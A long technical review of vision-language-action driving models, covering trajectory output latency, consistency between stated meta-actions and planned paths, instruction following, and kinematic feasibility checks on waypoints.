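On the road, the VLM stops after the reasoning, and a separate action head called the action expert produces the trajectory by flow matching. The action expert, which is smaller than the VLM but similar in structure, refines 64 noisy pairs of acceleration and curvature using the internal state that the VLM stored while processing the images, the car's motion and the written reasoning. During training, the researchers prevented the action expert's errors from changing the VLM, so the VLM learned about driving from the special tokens.

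NVIDIA's researchers timed three versions on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card. The last row of this table converts the total time into the distance a car covers at 15 metres per second (54 km/h).

| Stage | No written reasoning | Alpamayo-R1 | Trajectory written token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3 ms | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| Processing the input | 17 ms | 17 ms | 17 ms |
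| Writing 40 tokens of reasoning | none | 70 ms | 70 ms |
| Producing the trajectory | 9 ms | 9 ms | 222 ms |
| Total | 29 ms | 99 ms | 312 ms |
| Distance at 15 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.5 m | 4.7 m |

The distance is how far the car travels on its previous plan before a new one can respond to what the cameras recorded, excluding delays in the cameras and controls. Flow matching shortens this distance by 3.2 metres compared with writing the trajectory token by token. With flow matching, the written reasoning accounts for about 70% of the remaining delay.

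### Tokens, delay and distance

These timings work out to about 1.75 milliseconds per token, which gives a rough way to compare output forms. A waypoint such as (5.49,5.58) takes nine tokens if each bracket, comma and decimal point counts as one. Six waypoints with separators take about 60 tokens. The first three rows below are estimates at that rate, and the last is NVIDIA's measurement.

| Output | Length | Time | Distance at 15 m/s |
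|---|---|---|---|
| 6 waypoints as text | About 60 tokens | 105 ms | 1.6 m |
| 64 waypoints as text | About 640 tokens | 1,120 ms | 16.8 m |
| 64 steps as special tokens, two values each | 128 tokens | 224 ms | 3.4 m |
| 64 steps by flow matching | 5 passes | 9 ms | 0.1 m |

Writing waypoints as text is fast enough when the list is short, but too slow when it is long. Larger or less optimised models can be much slower. In *Think Densely, Act Sparsely*, the 7-billion-parameter model took 0.80 seconds per plan when it wrote plain coordinates, including the time to process the images. A car moving at 15 metres per second would travel 12 metres in that time.

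Token sequences can also be short. In a separate test, NVIDIA's researchers compared flow matching with a version of the same size that compressed the whole trajectory into six learned tokens. Flow matching was only 1.16 times as fast, but it produced better trajectories. Of these, 97% stayed within a comfortable range of acceleration, against 44% for the six tokens, and the average error of the best of six attempts was 0.64 metres instead of 0.68. The two versions also represented motion differently, so flow matching may not account for all of the improvement.

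### Alpamayo 2 and faster decoding

NVIDIA still combines a reasoning VLM with a separate action expert. *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026), the model card for the version released on 4 August, lists 32 billion parameters for the VLM and 2.3 billion for the action expert. The VLM is Cosmos 3 Super Reasoner, a newer model related to the one in Alpamayo-R1. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a summary page about the model family, the trajectory still has 64 waypoints. The model can also output meta-actions and answer questions about images, which helps developers label recordings.

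*NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) listed Alpamayo 2 Edge among the company's open models on 21 October, and NVIDIA published a technical description on 10 November. This version also has a diffusion action expert. Its delay on the in-car computer is 160 to 190 milliseconds, in which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 2.4 to 2.9 metres. The delay is longer than Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds, but the hardware is different, so the figures don't show that the newer model is slower.

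Reasoning takes most of the time in this design, so generating it only when needed saves more time than a faster action expert would. NVIDIA's diagram of Alpamayo 2 Edge also includes a draft model. Such models are usually used for speculative decoding, in which a small network proposes several tokens and the main network checks them together. This is faster than having the main network generate each token separately.

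Another approach is to shrink the network after training. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) removed 39.4% of the parameters of the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5. Without retraining, the complete system ran 1.37 times as fast and needed 36.6% less peak memory. Errors relative to recorded driving hardly changed when they removed almost 94% of one type of internal unit from the action expert, which suggests that this part was much larger than necessary.

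The VLM was harder to shrink because, in its later layers, the units most important for writing the reasoning often differed from those most important for the trajectory. Removing units based on their importance to only one task damaged the other, so Kim and colleagues kept units that ranked highly for either.

WAM-Diff2, from Fudan University and the Chinese company Yinwang, generates tokens faster by filling in blocks of 32 in parallel and revising them over several rounds. It uses one token format for answers, object locations and trajectories. Switching an existing model directly to large blocks cut its NAVSIM score from 88.1 to 84.1. Increasing the block size in stages, from 1 to 4, 8, 16 and then 32, avoided most of this loss, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *解码提速15.1倍、多任务性能不降* (2026).

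The time per token fell from 22.7 milliseconds to 1.5. Generating 60 tokens would then take 0.09 seconds instead of 1.4, and the car would travel 1.4 metres in that time instead of 20. Parallel decoding alone made generation 2.8 times faster. The rest of the 15-fold improvement came from software optimised for the graphics card, some of which could probably also speed up a model that generates one token at a time. Alpamayo-R1 already produced ordinary tokens at 1.75 milliseconds each, though on different hardware and with a different network.

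Revising the tokens also seems to limit the build-up of errors. On 12,146 NAVSIM examples, the average waypoint error was 0.559 metres, compared with 0.594 metres for the version that generated tokens in sequence. The gap grew from 0.002 metres at the first waypoint to 0.082 metres at the eighth, as one would expect if exposure bias were part of the cause.

### Is there still a case for plain text?

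The strongest practical reason to give the trajectory as text is that this works with almost any language model. Mao and colleagues could train GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service without access to the model's internal state, whereas adding a separate action head would have required that access. Engineers can also read the output directly.

*Think Densely, Act Sparsely* also argues that a separate action decoder may weaken the link between scene understanding and planning, so that less of the VLM's knowledge reaches the trajectory. The paper cites LECDrive's NAVSIM score of 89.81, against 87.5 for AdaThinkDrive, which it classes as a model with a separate decoder. However, LECDrive also learned from three specialised vision networks, which raised its score from 88.49 to 89.81. It uses codebook tokens, so its result supports keeping the trajectory inside the language model more than it supports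 writing the trajectory as plain numbers. VGGDrive, which scores 88.76, is better evidence that a model can write ordinary coordinates and still score well.

Generating the trajectory as text adds delay, and the text can be malformed. A missing bracket or an extra waypoint can make the output unreadable to the control program, which then needs a fallback. A regression head avoids this problem because it always returns the right number of values.

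Rounding is also a problem when waypoints are close together in time. If the model writes positions to the nearest centimetre, rounding can change the acceleration calculated from three successive waypoints by up to 0.08 metres per second squared when they are half a second apart, which hardly matters. When they are a tenth of a second apart, the error can reach 2 metres per second squared, which is comparable to ordinary braking.

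Plain text is therefore a sensible choice for a few widely spaced waypoints, especially in research or when labelling recordings, where a one-second delay does no harm. For a plan with ten waypoints per second in a moving car, the evidence favours a separate head, or at least a much more compact set of tokens.

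## How is a decision in words tied to the waypoints?

A meta-action is the model's short decision in words. An engineer or a passenger can rely on it only if the trajectory matches it, and training a model to produce both does not guarantee a match.

### DriveVLM's staged plan

DriveVLM planned in three stages. It first wrote a sequence of meta-actions from 17 categories, such as accelerating, turning left, changing lane and waiting. It then wrote a fuller description with an action, a subject and a duration. The subject is whatever the car is responding to, such as a pedestrian or a traffic signal, and the duration is how long the action lasts or when it starts. Finally, it wrote the waypoints as text. At a crossing, for example, the meta-actions might be "decelerate, wait, accelerate", the description might be "wait for the pedestrian until she has crossed", and the waypoints would be close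 together before the crossing.

Tian and colleagues labelled a moment 0.5 to 1 second before each manoeuvre. Annotators picked actions and decisions from a list, and three people checked every label. An algorithm then scored the model by comparing the model's sequence of meta-actions with the human one. There is often more than one way to describe a manoeuvre, so a language model supplied equivalent sequences. This score compares only words, so it doesn't show whether the waypoints carry out the meta-actions. The only link between the two in DriveVLM is that the network writes the meta-actions first, so it can use them when it writes the waypoints but doesn't have to.

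### Computing the decision from the recording

Later systems mostly compute the decision from the recorded path, which is cheaper and ensures that label and path agree. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMA*, use these rules for speed over a 5-second horizon:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Stop | Speed never exceeds 1.33 m/s, and the car moves less than about 2 m |
| Decelerate | Speed falls by at least 0.448 m/s per second |
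| Keep | Speed changes by less than either limit |
| Accelerate | Speed rises by at least 0.429 m/s per second |

The thresholds come from grouping similar trajectories in the training data and finding the boundaries between the groups.

The direction label depends on heading and sideways movement. A path counts as nearly straight if the heading changes by no more than 15 degrees and the car stays within 1.5 metres of its original line. If such a path ends more than 0.75 metres to the left, its label is "slight left shift". A path that bends further left could be a turn, a lane change or a curve in the road, and geometry alone isn't always enough to distinguish them. In those cases, a model is given three front camera images and chooses a label from a short list.

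*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) defines its labels differently. It labels a 3-second path "stop" if the car ends below 0.5 metres per second. Otherwise the label is "slow" or "accelerate" if the speed has changed by more than 1 metre per second, and "keep" if it hasn't. A car that brakes from 10 metres per second to a halt is therefore stopping in Commit2Drive but decelerating in DriveMA, where "stop" means that the car hardly moves. Because of such differences, consistency scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

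### Why the path can ignore the words

In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a car is stopped at a traffic light that has turned green. Their model, trained only by imitation, wrote "accelerate" and then produced a trajectory in which the car hardly moved.

Bad labels are one cause of such mismatches. Zhang and colleagues checked the training labels of MindDrive, an earlier driving model, and found that the stated speed decision matched what the driver did over the next 3 seconds in only 40% of frames.

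But a mismatch can arise even when every label is correct. A recording contains one decision and one path for each scene. Suppose a planner P uses both the scene x and the decision c, and c(x) is the decision recorded for that scene. Zhang and colleagues point out that another planner could ignore whatever decision it receives and still produce the same paths on the training data:

P′(x, c) = P(x, c(x))

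Both planners have the same training error, so imitation does not favor the one that follows the decision. It also doesn't define what either planner should do when the decision differs from the driver's. A network may still use the words as a shortcut. After imitation alone, DriveMA's path matched its words in about 91% of cases.

### How researchers measure consistency

The usual method is to apply the labelling rule to the planned path and compare the result with the stated decision. Zhang and colleagues call the share of mismatches the say-do gap:

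say-do gap = (1/N) Σ [Φ(aₜ) ≠ dₜ]

Here dₜ is the decision stated in frame t, aₜ is the planned trajectory, and Φ is the rule that labels a trajectory with a decision. The bracket equals 1 if dₜ differs from the label Φ gives aₜ, and 0 if they agree. The say-exec gap uses the trajectory the car drove instead of the planned one.

MindDrive had a say-do gap of 83.5%. In the most common conflict, its decision in words was to maintain speed, but its planned trajectory showed the car accelerating. This happened in one simulated run as a pedestrian was crossing, and the car hit the pedestrian.

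A small gap can also be misleading. A model that always writes "keep" and usually drives at a steady speed will have a small gap even if the two outputs are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues therefore also divide the gap by the gap expected from unrelated outputs with the same frequencies. ORION, another driving model, had a gap of only 23.8% on the simpler question of whether to yield, but its adjusted gap was 0.97, where 1 means no better than chance.

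Consistency also doesn't measure whether the decision is right. A model that writes "accelerate" at a red light and then accelerates is consistent. When MindDrive's words and path conflicted on recorded driving, the words were wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%. Forcing the path to match the words would have made the driving worse, so a fix for inconsistency must also improve the decisions.

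### DriveMA: a reward for matching

DriveMA outputs one meta-action for the whole 5 seconds, with a speed part and a direction part, and then five waypoints. Zheng and colleagues also tried splitting the speed decision into one-second steps. When correct, these decisions gave the planner more information than a single correct decision, but they were harder to predict. The number of speed patterns in the training data rose from 4 to 221, and the benefit disappeared when the model had to choose the decisions itself.

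In an earlier version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues also compared meta-actions with written reasoning. The table gives the error in metres at 5 seconds on difficult Waymo recordings, for models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. For the last column, the researchers gave the models the correct text.

| Written before the waypoints | 2B | 4B | 9B | 9B, correct text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
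| Nothing | 4.02 | 3.64 | 3.62 | – |
| Open-ended reasoning | 3.93 | 3.57 | 3.52 | 2.29 |
| Structured reasoning | 3.88 | 3.54 | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| One meta-action | 3.62 | 3.49 | 3.49 | 2.38 |

The meta-action's lead over structured reasoning shrinks from 0.26 metres in the smallest model to 0.01 metres in the largest. The main reasons to use meta-actions are therefore their advantage in small models and their shorter delay.

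After imitation, DriveMA goes through reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the words and the path. The words earn a reward for matching the driver's decision. The path earns this reward:

r = R_traj + 0.5 × R_cons

R_traj measures the quality of the trajectory. The rule turns the path back into a decision, and R_cons measures how well that decision agrees with the words. Only the waypoint tokens receive credit for R_cons, so the model can't earn it by choosing a decision to fit a path it would have produced anyway. Consistency reached 98.79% with separate rewards, compared with 95.95% when Zheng and colleagues combined all the rewards into one score for the whole answer.

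Rewarding only the trajectory lowered consistency from 91.31% to 88.50%, so better driving does not automatically make the words match the path. Adding a consistency reward to the trajectory reward raised consistency to 98.80% but improved driving little. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, which uses experts' ratings of trajectories, rose from 8.009 to 8.052. On the most challenging subset, the score fell from 7.146 to 7.029, and it recovered to 7.251 only when the researchers also rewarded correct decisions.

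The check groups left turns with left lane changes because it may not be possible to tell them apart from the path alone. If the model writes "left lane change" but plans a left turn into a side street, the check can still count the words and the path as consistent.

### Commit2Drive: training on what the driver didn't do

To make the planner's path depend on the decision, Commit2Drive gives the planner several decisions for the same scene, each with its own correct path. Each decision is one of four speed commands with a target, such as "slow to 7 metres per second" or "stop within 16 metres". The navigation command still sets the direction.

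To create the extra examples, a program keeps the route that the driver took and changes the speed along it. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the rules give these versions:

| Command | Speed after 3 s | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 11.5 m/s | 32.6 m |
| Keep | 10 m/s | 30 m |
| Slow | 7 m/s | 24.8 m |
| Stop | 0 m/s | 12.4 m |

Zhang and colleagues call the versions that the driver didn't choose counterfactual executions. The program discards any in which the car would hit another road user in the recording or break a rule about red lights or stop signs. It doesn't check whether the car stays on the road. On average, 2.67 commands per scene remain. A planner that ignores the command can't fit all of these paths, because the scene is the same and only the command differs.

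The command reaches the planner through what the researchers call a Maneuver Bank. This is a table with one learned list of 64 numbers for each of the four commands. The system looks up the list, adjusts it for the target and the current speed, and passes it to the part that produces the trajectory. Training then minimises this quantity for each permitted command, along with terms that train the bank itself:

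L = 3|a − ā| + max(0, 0.3 − ρ) + |Θ(a) − θ|

The first term compares the planned path a with the correct path ā for that command. The second term penalises any path whose planned speed is within 0.3 metres per second of the boundary of the range for the command, where ρ is how far the speed lies inside that range. The third term compares the target that the path reaches, Θ(a), with the commanded target θ.

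Zhang and colleagues measured a say-do gap, or mismatch between the stated decision and the path, of 1.8% for Commit2Drive before its final stage of reinforcement learning, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive on the same ten simulated routes. When they forced the command to a different value, Commit2Drive's path matched it in at least 99% of recorded frames, and MindDrive's in 27% to 30%. MindDrive's commands select among seven candidate paths, but these were nearly identical, with endpoints for different decisions only 0.51 metres apart on average.

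The counterfactual examples mattered most. Without them, the say-do gap rose from 2% to 25%, and the driving score on Bench2Drive, a simulated test of 220 short routes, fell from 76.5 to 73.6. With reinforcement learning, the full system reached a driving score of 78.50 and completed 55.91% of routes successfully. MindDrive's published results are almost the same, at 78.04 and 55.09%, but Zhang and colleagues got 73.24 and 46.59% when they ran it themselves. SimLingo, a model of similar size trained on a different dataset, scored higher, at 85.07 and 67.27%.

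The car's motion still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. The system replans at every step, so a decision to accelerate may give way to a decision to brake half a second later. Even when each plan matches its stated decision, a passenger who heard "slowing down" would often see the car do something else over the next 3 seconds.

### Revising a wrong decision

If the path follows the words, the quality of the decision matters more. *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a model that writes timed meta-actions, such as "keep speed" for the first 0.9 seconds and then "accelerate". The model produced six trajectories per scene, and the best one had an average error of 0.84 metres. When the researchers supplied the correct meta-actions, that error fell to 0.48 metres.

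Peng and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error comes from wrong decisions. This probably overstates the share due to decisions, because they computed the correct meta-actions from the recorded future. A label that gives the exact moment the driver began to brake contains information that even a perfect decision-maker might not have.

To fix this, the researchers have the model check its own decision. After the first set of meta-actions, it writes either "Action:" and the trajectory, or "Thinking:" and a short explanation of what is wrong, followed by corrected meta-actions and then the trajectory. To create training examples, the researchers ran an earlier version on recorded scenes and looked for cases where the correct meta-actions would have improved a poor trajectory. A larger model then wrote the explanations of what was wrong with the original plan. The error calculated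 in training excludes the faulty meta-actions, so the model doesn't learn to repeat them.

The best-of-six error fell from 0.84 to 0.77 metres, and the collision rate from 2.24% to 1.91%. The model reasoned in about 15% of cases, mostly difficult ones. Forcing it to reason every time raised the error to 0.93 metres and made the revised meta-actions less accurate than the originals. This is probably because its training examples of criticism all came from scenes with a faulty plan, so it criticised good plans too.

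Much of the improvement seems to come from extra training on hard scenes. A version trained on the same selected scenes without the explanations had an error of 0.79 metres, achieving about two-thirds of the total gain. Counterfactual VLA also scored 0.79 with thinking switched off. Its average error across all six trajectories, rather than the best one, was slightly lower without thinking (1.49 metres) than with it (1.56). A second round of training narrowed that difference, reducing the average with thinking to 1.50 metres while the model used thinking in only 8% of cases.

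### Alpamayo-R1: linking decisions to causes

Counterfactual VLA's meta-actions describe how the car moves. *Alpamayo-R1* adds a second kind of label that also covers why it moves that way. These labels come from a closed list of seven speed decisions and eight steering decisions, and each example has at most one of each. The list separates decisions that can look the same in a speed graph. For example, slowing behind a car in the same lane is "lead obstacle following", slowing for a pedestrian with priority is "yield", and slowing for a bend is "speed adaptation".

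Annotators then link the decision to its causes, in an order designed to prevent hindsight bias. They first watch only the 2 seconds before the decision and mark anything that might affect it. They then watch the next 6 seconds, choose the decision the driver made, and write an explanation using the causes already marked. They have to prefer the immediate cause. For a car third in a queue at a red light, this is the stopped car in front, not the light.

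People can't label enough data this way, so GPT-5 labels most of it, using the same separation of past and future. A program finds moments worth labelling by checking ten times a second for small changes in motion, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". NVIDIA's researchers had GPT-5 score the results by answering true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. Its answers agreed with human judgements 92% of the time. By this measure, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher for causal reasoning than free-form explanations did.

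After imitation learning, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good reasoning, a good trajectory and agreement between the two. NVIDIA reports that this improved consistency by 37%, but that figure alone doesn't show how many mismatches remain. If it is a relative gain, a model that was consistent in 60% of cases would become consistent in 82%.

### Instructions from people

The path has to depend on a passenger's instruction, just as it has to depend on the model's own decision. *Vega* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses NAVSIM recordings to build a dataset of about 100,000 scenes with instructions. In most cases, a VLM looked at what the driver did next and wrote an instruction that would have led to it. The aim is to handle requests beyond "turn left" or "go straight", such as overtaking the car in front to catch the next green light.

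With ordinary training on these examples, the model had trouble producing feasible trajectories and following instructions accurately. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how little information a short list of waypoints provides for learning. They therefore trained Vega to also generate a future camera image based on the instruction and the planned movement. This gives the model feedback, across the whole image, on what its actions would lead to.

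Vega's published examples show different paths for different instructions in the same scene, but they were selected, so they don't show how often Vega follows instructions. The dataset also has the weakness that Zhang and colleagues identified. Each instruction describes what the driver did anyway, so a model could often get the path right without using the instruction. Good driving scores therefore don't show that Vega follows instructions.

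SimLingo's training deals with this more directly by simulating alternative futures for a scene and pairing each one with an instruction. When Zhang and colleagues tested the model on about 4,900 simulated frames, it followed "stop" in 99.6% of them, "slower" in 94.1% and "faster" in 99.9%. But when they replaced the model's own commentary with a different decision, the path matched the new decision in only 32% of cases. The model followed instructions much more reliably than its own commentary, presumably because only the instructions were paired with alternative paths in training.

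### What happens when the instruction is unsafe?

A planner that reliably follows instructions may also follow bad ones. The SimLingo figures measure only obedience, so they don't show how often following the instruction "faster" meant speeding up towards an obstacle.

In Commit2Drive, Zhang and colleagues forced the command "accelerate" in nearly all of 10,806 recorded frames, and the planned path accelerated in 99.1% of them. A red light applied to the car's lane in 22.8% of the frames. Even if every path that didn't accelerate was at a red light, the planner still accelerated in more than 95% of the red-light frames. Some of the lights were presumably far enough away for this to be harmless, but the planner evidently doesn't override the command on its own, even though its training had excluded acceleration at red lights.

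Commit2Drive applies its protection earlier, when the language model chooses a command. If the system detects a red light for its lane, it removes "keep" and "accelerate" from the options. This fails if the cameras miss the light. The collision check used in training can't run on the road, because it requires knowing where other vehicles will go next. Commands from outside rules bypass the list of options and go straight to the planner. When Zhang and colleagues connected two such rules, for red lights and imminent collisions, the planner carried out 7,372 of 7,375 commands, but the driving score on ten routes fell slightly, from 53.09 to 51.57.

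Vega's dataset probably contains few unsafe instructions that a model could learn to refuse, because most of its instructions describe what human drivers went on to do. To teach a model to refuse, developers would need examples of unsafe instructions paired with the safe path the car should take instead.

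## Can the car physically follow the waypoints?

A trajectory can match the stated decision and still be impossible to drive. Most models can output any list of coordinates, including one in which the car jumps two metres sideways or stops instantly between two waypoints. A trajectory is kinematically feasible if a car could follow it within its limits of steering, acceleration and grip. An engineer can check much of this with arithmetic on the waypoints, without the images or the model.

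### From positions to accelerations

Suppose the waypoints are Δt seconds apart, and dᵢ is the straight-line distance from the previous position to waypoint i. Dividing distance by time gives speed, and repeating the step gives acceleration and then jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes:

vᵢ = dᵢ / Δt

aᵢ = (vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ) / Δt

jᵢ = (aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ) / Δt

Passengers feel jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, as a lurch. Speed, acceleration and jerk are calculated in turn from the differences between consecutive values, so each step gives one value fewer than the last. The car's present position and six waypoints therefore give six speeds, five accelerations and four jerks.

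The direction of each step gives the heading. With x pointing ahead and y to the left, it is:

θᵢ = atan2(yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁, xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)

Curvature is how sharply the path bends, and equals one divided by the turning radius. To estimate it, the engineer divides the change in heading by the distance over which it happens, where sᵢ is the average length of the steps before and after the waypoint:

κᵢ = (θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) / sᵢ

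Speed and curvature together give the lateral acceleration, which pushes passengers towards the outside of a bend:

a_lat = v²κ

Lateral acceleration increases with the square of speed, so a bend that is easy at one speed can be impossible at twice that speed. On a bend with a 50-metre radius, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has a lateral acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, it is 8 metres per second squared, which is about the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road.

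### Limits of steering, grip and comfort

The kinematic bicycle model links curvature to steering. It treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another:

κ = tan δ / L

Here δ is the angle of the front wheel and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. A small car with a wheelbase of 2.6 metres and front wheels that turn by up to 35 degrees has a minimum turning radius of 3.7 metres. The formula describes the path of the middle of the rear axle and assumes that the tyres roll without slipping, which is reasonable in gentle driving. The wheels also take time to turn, so the curvature can't change instantly.

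Grip sets a second limit, on braking and cornering combined:

√(a² + a_lat²) ≤ μg

Here g is 9.8 metres per second squared, and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. It is about 0.8 on dry asphalt, often around half that in the wet, and about 0.1 on ice. On a dry road, a car cornering at 6 metres per second squared can brake at only about 5.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeaXDrive*, combine the steering limit with a limit on lateral acceleration:

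κ_max = min(0.166, 6/v²)

Two limits determine how tightly the planned path may curve. The steering limit comes from the 6-metre turning radius of the Chrysler Pacifica, the minivan used to record the nuPlan data. The other limit is a lateral acceleration of 6 metres per second squared. Below 6 metres per second (22 km/h), the steering limit is stricter. Above that speed, the lateral acceleration limit is stricter, and the smallest permitted radius grows to 37.5 metres at 15 metres per second and 150 metres at 30.

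The steering limit is probably too strict, because carmakers normally quote the turning radius of the outer front wheel, and the middle of the rear axle follows a tighter curve. The lateral limit is generous. Wang and colleagues chose it for manoeuvres close to the car's handling limit, and on many wet roads the tyres would slide before the car reached it.

Comfort limits are much lower than physical ones. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) compares a trajectory's acceleration and jerk with fixed thresholds, though users of the benchmark can change them. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues based the thresholds for all their measures on legal requirements and natural human driving. Comfort counts for only 2 of the 16 points in nuPlan's weighted average and 2 of the 12 in NAVSIM's, so a planner can fail every comfort check and still score well.

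### Checking GPT-Driver's right turn

The expected answer in Mao and colleagues' right-turn example is a good test case. Its six waypoints are half a second apart. In this table, speed and heading describe the step that ends at each waypoint, and the last three columns compare that step with the next one.

| Waypoint (metres right, metres ahead) | Speed | Heading, to the right | Acceleration | Turning radius | Lateral acceleration |
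|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11, 1.14 | 2.29 m/s | 5.5° | 0.18 m/s² | 6.0 m | 0.9 m/s² |
| 0.45, 2.28 | 2.38 m/s | 16.6° | 0.70 m/s² | 5.7 m | 1.1 m/s² |
| 1.12, 3.47 | 2.73 m/s | 29.4° | 0.56 m/s² | 5.4 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 2.18, 4.54 | 3.01 m/s | 44.7° | 0.58 m/s² | 5.0 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 3.65, 5.29 | 3.30 m/s | 63.0° | 0.85 m/s² | 5.6 m | 2.2 m/s² |
| 5.49, 5.58 | 3.73 m/s | 81.0° | – | – | – |

A small car can make this turn. With a 2.6-metre wheelbase, its front wheels must be at an angle of about 28 degrees at the tightest point. The largest combined acceleration is 2.4 metres per second squared, which is within the tyres' grip on a dry or wet road but not on ice. The same path would fail the FeaXDrive check, because four of the five radii are below 6 metres. Whether a trajectory is feasible therefore depends on the vehicle, and a model trained on recordings from a small car may plan turns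 that a van can't make.

Whether the car can follow the waypoints depends on their timing as well as the shape of the path. If a control program treated the waypoints as a quarter of a second apart instead of half a second, every speed would double and the lateral acceleration would reach 8.9 metres per second squared, more than most tyres can provide.

The example's meta-action is to turn right "with a constant speed", but in the plan the car first slows from 2.92 metres per second, at about 1.3 metres per second squared, and then speeds up. Its speed is 63% higher in the last step than in the first. The label makes more sense as a description of the average speed, which is almost the same as the car's initial speed.

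Whether the label is wrong depends on which starting speed is used. Commit2Drive's rule counts a speed increase of more than 1 metre per second over 3 seconds as accelerating. The car ends 1.43 metres per second faster than in its first planned step, which gives "accelerate", but only 0.81 metres per second faster than it was going before the plan began, which gives "keep".

The start of the turn looks harder to drive than its tightest point. The car's yaw rate is zero, so its front wheels are pointing straight ahead, but to reach the first waypoint it would have to turn them to 24 degrees instantly and follow a 6-metre radius. This check may be misleading, because the expected answers come from recorded driving and a real car presumably drove something close to this path. The coordinates may describe a sensor ahead of the rear axle, which would swing sideways as soon as the car starts to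 rotate and make the start of the turn look sharper than it is. Engineers need to know which point on the car the waypoints refer to before they reject a plan.

### How rounding creates false alarms

GPT-Driver writes positions to the nearest centimetre, so each coordinate can be wrong by half a centimetre. The acceleration along one axis depends on three positions:

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

In the worst case, the three rounding errors add up to 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 centimetres. Dividing by Δt² turns this into an acceleration error of 0.08 m/s² when the waypoints are half a second apart and 2 m/s² when they are a tenth of a second apart. Jerk is far more sensitive to rounding because it depends on four positions and divides by Δt³.

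| Time between waypoints | False acceleration, up to | False jerk, up to | False curvature at 3 m/s, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.08 m/s² | 0.32 m/s³ | 0.009 per metre |
| 0.1 s | 2 m/s² | 40 m/s³ | 0.22 per metre |

These are worst cases, and a typical error in acceleration is about a third of the maximum. Even so, jerk calculated from positions rounded to the centimetre and a tenth of a second apart is useless. The last column shows that rounding could make a slow car on a straight path appear to turn with a radius of 4.5 metres, tighter than the Pacifica can turn. In the right-turn example, rounding could change the calculated accelerations only slightly, and the rise in speed is real.

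Another GPT-Driver output contains both a false alarm and a real fault. The meta-action is to slow down to zero, and the last three waypoints are (0.03, 1.04), (0.04, 1.04) and (0.04, 1.35). Between the first two, the car moves only one centimetre, directly to the right. Taken literally, its heading swings 90 degrees to the right and then back, with a radius of less than 4 centimetres. This apparent turn is a false alarm caused by rounding when the car has practically stopped. The real fault is that the car then moves 31 centimetres forwards when it should be stopping.

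In the final step, however, the car moves 31 centimetres in half a second, which is far too much to be a rounding error. The decision was to stop, but the car almost stops and then sets off again at 0.62 metres per second. If an engineer removed the false alarm by ignoring every waypoint at very low speed, the check could miss this fault.

A gentler remedy is to smooth the positions before calculating curvature, and to set a minimum step length so that the calculation never divides by a number close to zero. Wang and colleagues do both. Even so, 826 of the 1,380 trajectories that broke the curvature limit in their baseline planner did so at less than 2 metres per second. Many of these probably have irregular waypoints rather than a turn too tight for the car.

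### Predicting controls instead of positions

A model can avoid some impossible paths if, like *Alpamayo-R1*, it outputs controls, here acceleration a and curvature κ, and a formula works out the positions. The formula is a unicycle model, which treats the car as a single point that always moves in the direction it faces. Each step lasts Δt = 0.1 seconds, and a prime marks the value at the end of the step:

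v′ = v + aΔt

θ′ = θ + κvΔt + ½κaΔt²

x′ = x + ½Δt(v cos θ + v′ cos θ′)

y′ = y + ½Δt(v sin θ + v′ sin θ′)

The first line updates the speed. The second multiplies curvature by the distance covered, which reverses the earlier calculation of curvature from heading. The last two move the car using the average of its velocities at the start and end of the step.

For example, suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second with an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and a curvature of 0.02 per metre. After one 0.1-second step, its speed is 10.1 metres per second and its heading has changed by 0.0201 radians, or 1.15 degrees. It has moved 1.005 metres forwards and 1 centimetre sideways. Repeating this calculation for 64 steps gives a 6.4-second trajectory.

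The unicycle and bicycle models describe the same kind of motion. The unicycle takes curvature directly, so the network doesn't need to know the wheelbase. Engineers can convert curvature into a steering angle for a particular car afterwards:

δ = arctan(Lκ)

Training requires the opposite conversion, from recorded positions to controls. Calculating acceleration directly from the positions would work badly, because an error of just 2 centimetres in each position could add up to 8 metres per second squared. NVIDIA's researchers instead look for controls that reproduce the recorded path closely without fluctuating much. They use least squares with Tikhonov regularisation, whose general form is to minimise:

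Σ |pᵢ(u) − p̂ᵢ|² + λ|Γu|²

Here u is the sequence of controls, pᵢ(u) is the position it leads to, and p̂ᵢ is the recorded position. The second term penalises controls that are large or change quickly, depending on the choice of Γ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too small, the noise remains, but if it is too large, the method can also smooth out a real emergency stop, so the model learns from gentler braking than the driver's. The researchers report that predicting controls led to better closed-loop driving than predicting positions.

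This method ensures that the car never slides sideways and that its position, heading and speed are consistent with each other. But the equations don't limit the controls, so they allow braking at 30 metres per second squared or a turn with a radius of 1 metre. They also allow the curvature to change from 0.1 per metre left to 0.1 per metre right in one step, which would require a small car to turn its front wheels through 29 degrees in a tenth of a second.

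Special tokens cover only a predefined range of values, so they limit acceleration and curvature separately. A continuous action head needs its own limits. In either case, curvature also needs to be checked against speed. A curvature of 0.05 per metre is easy at walking pace, but at 20 metres per second it means a lateral acceleration of 20 metres per second squared.

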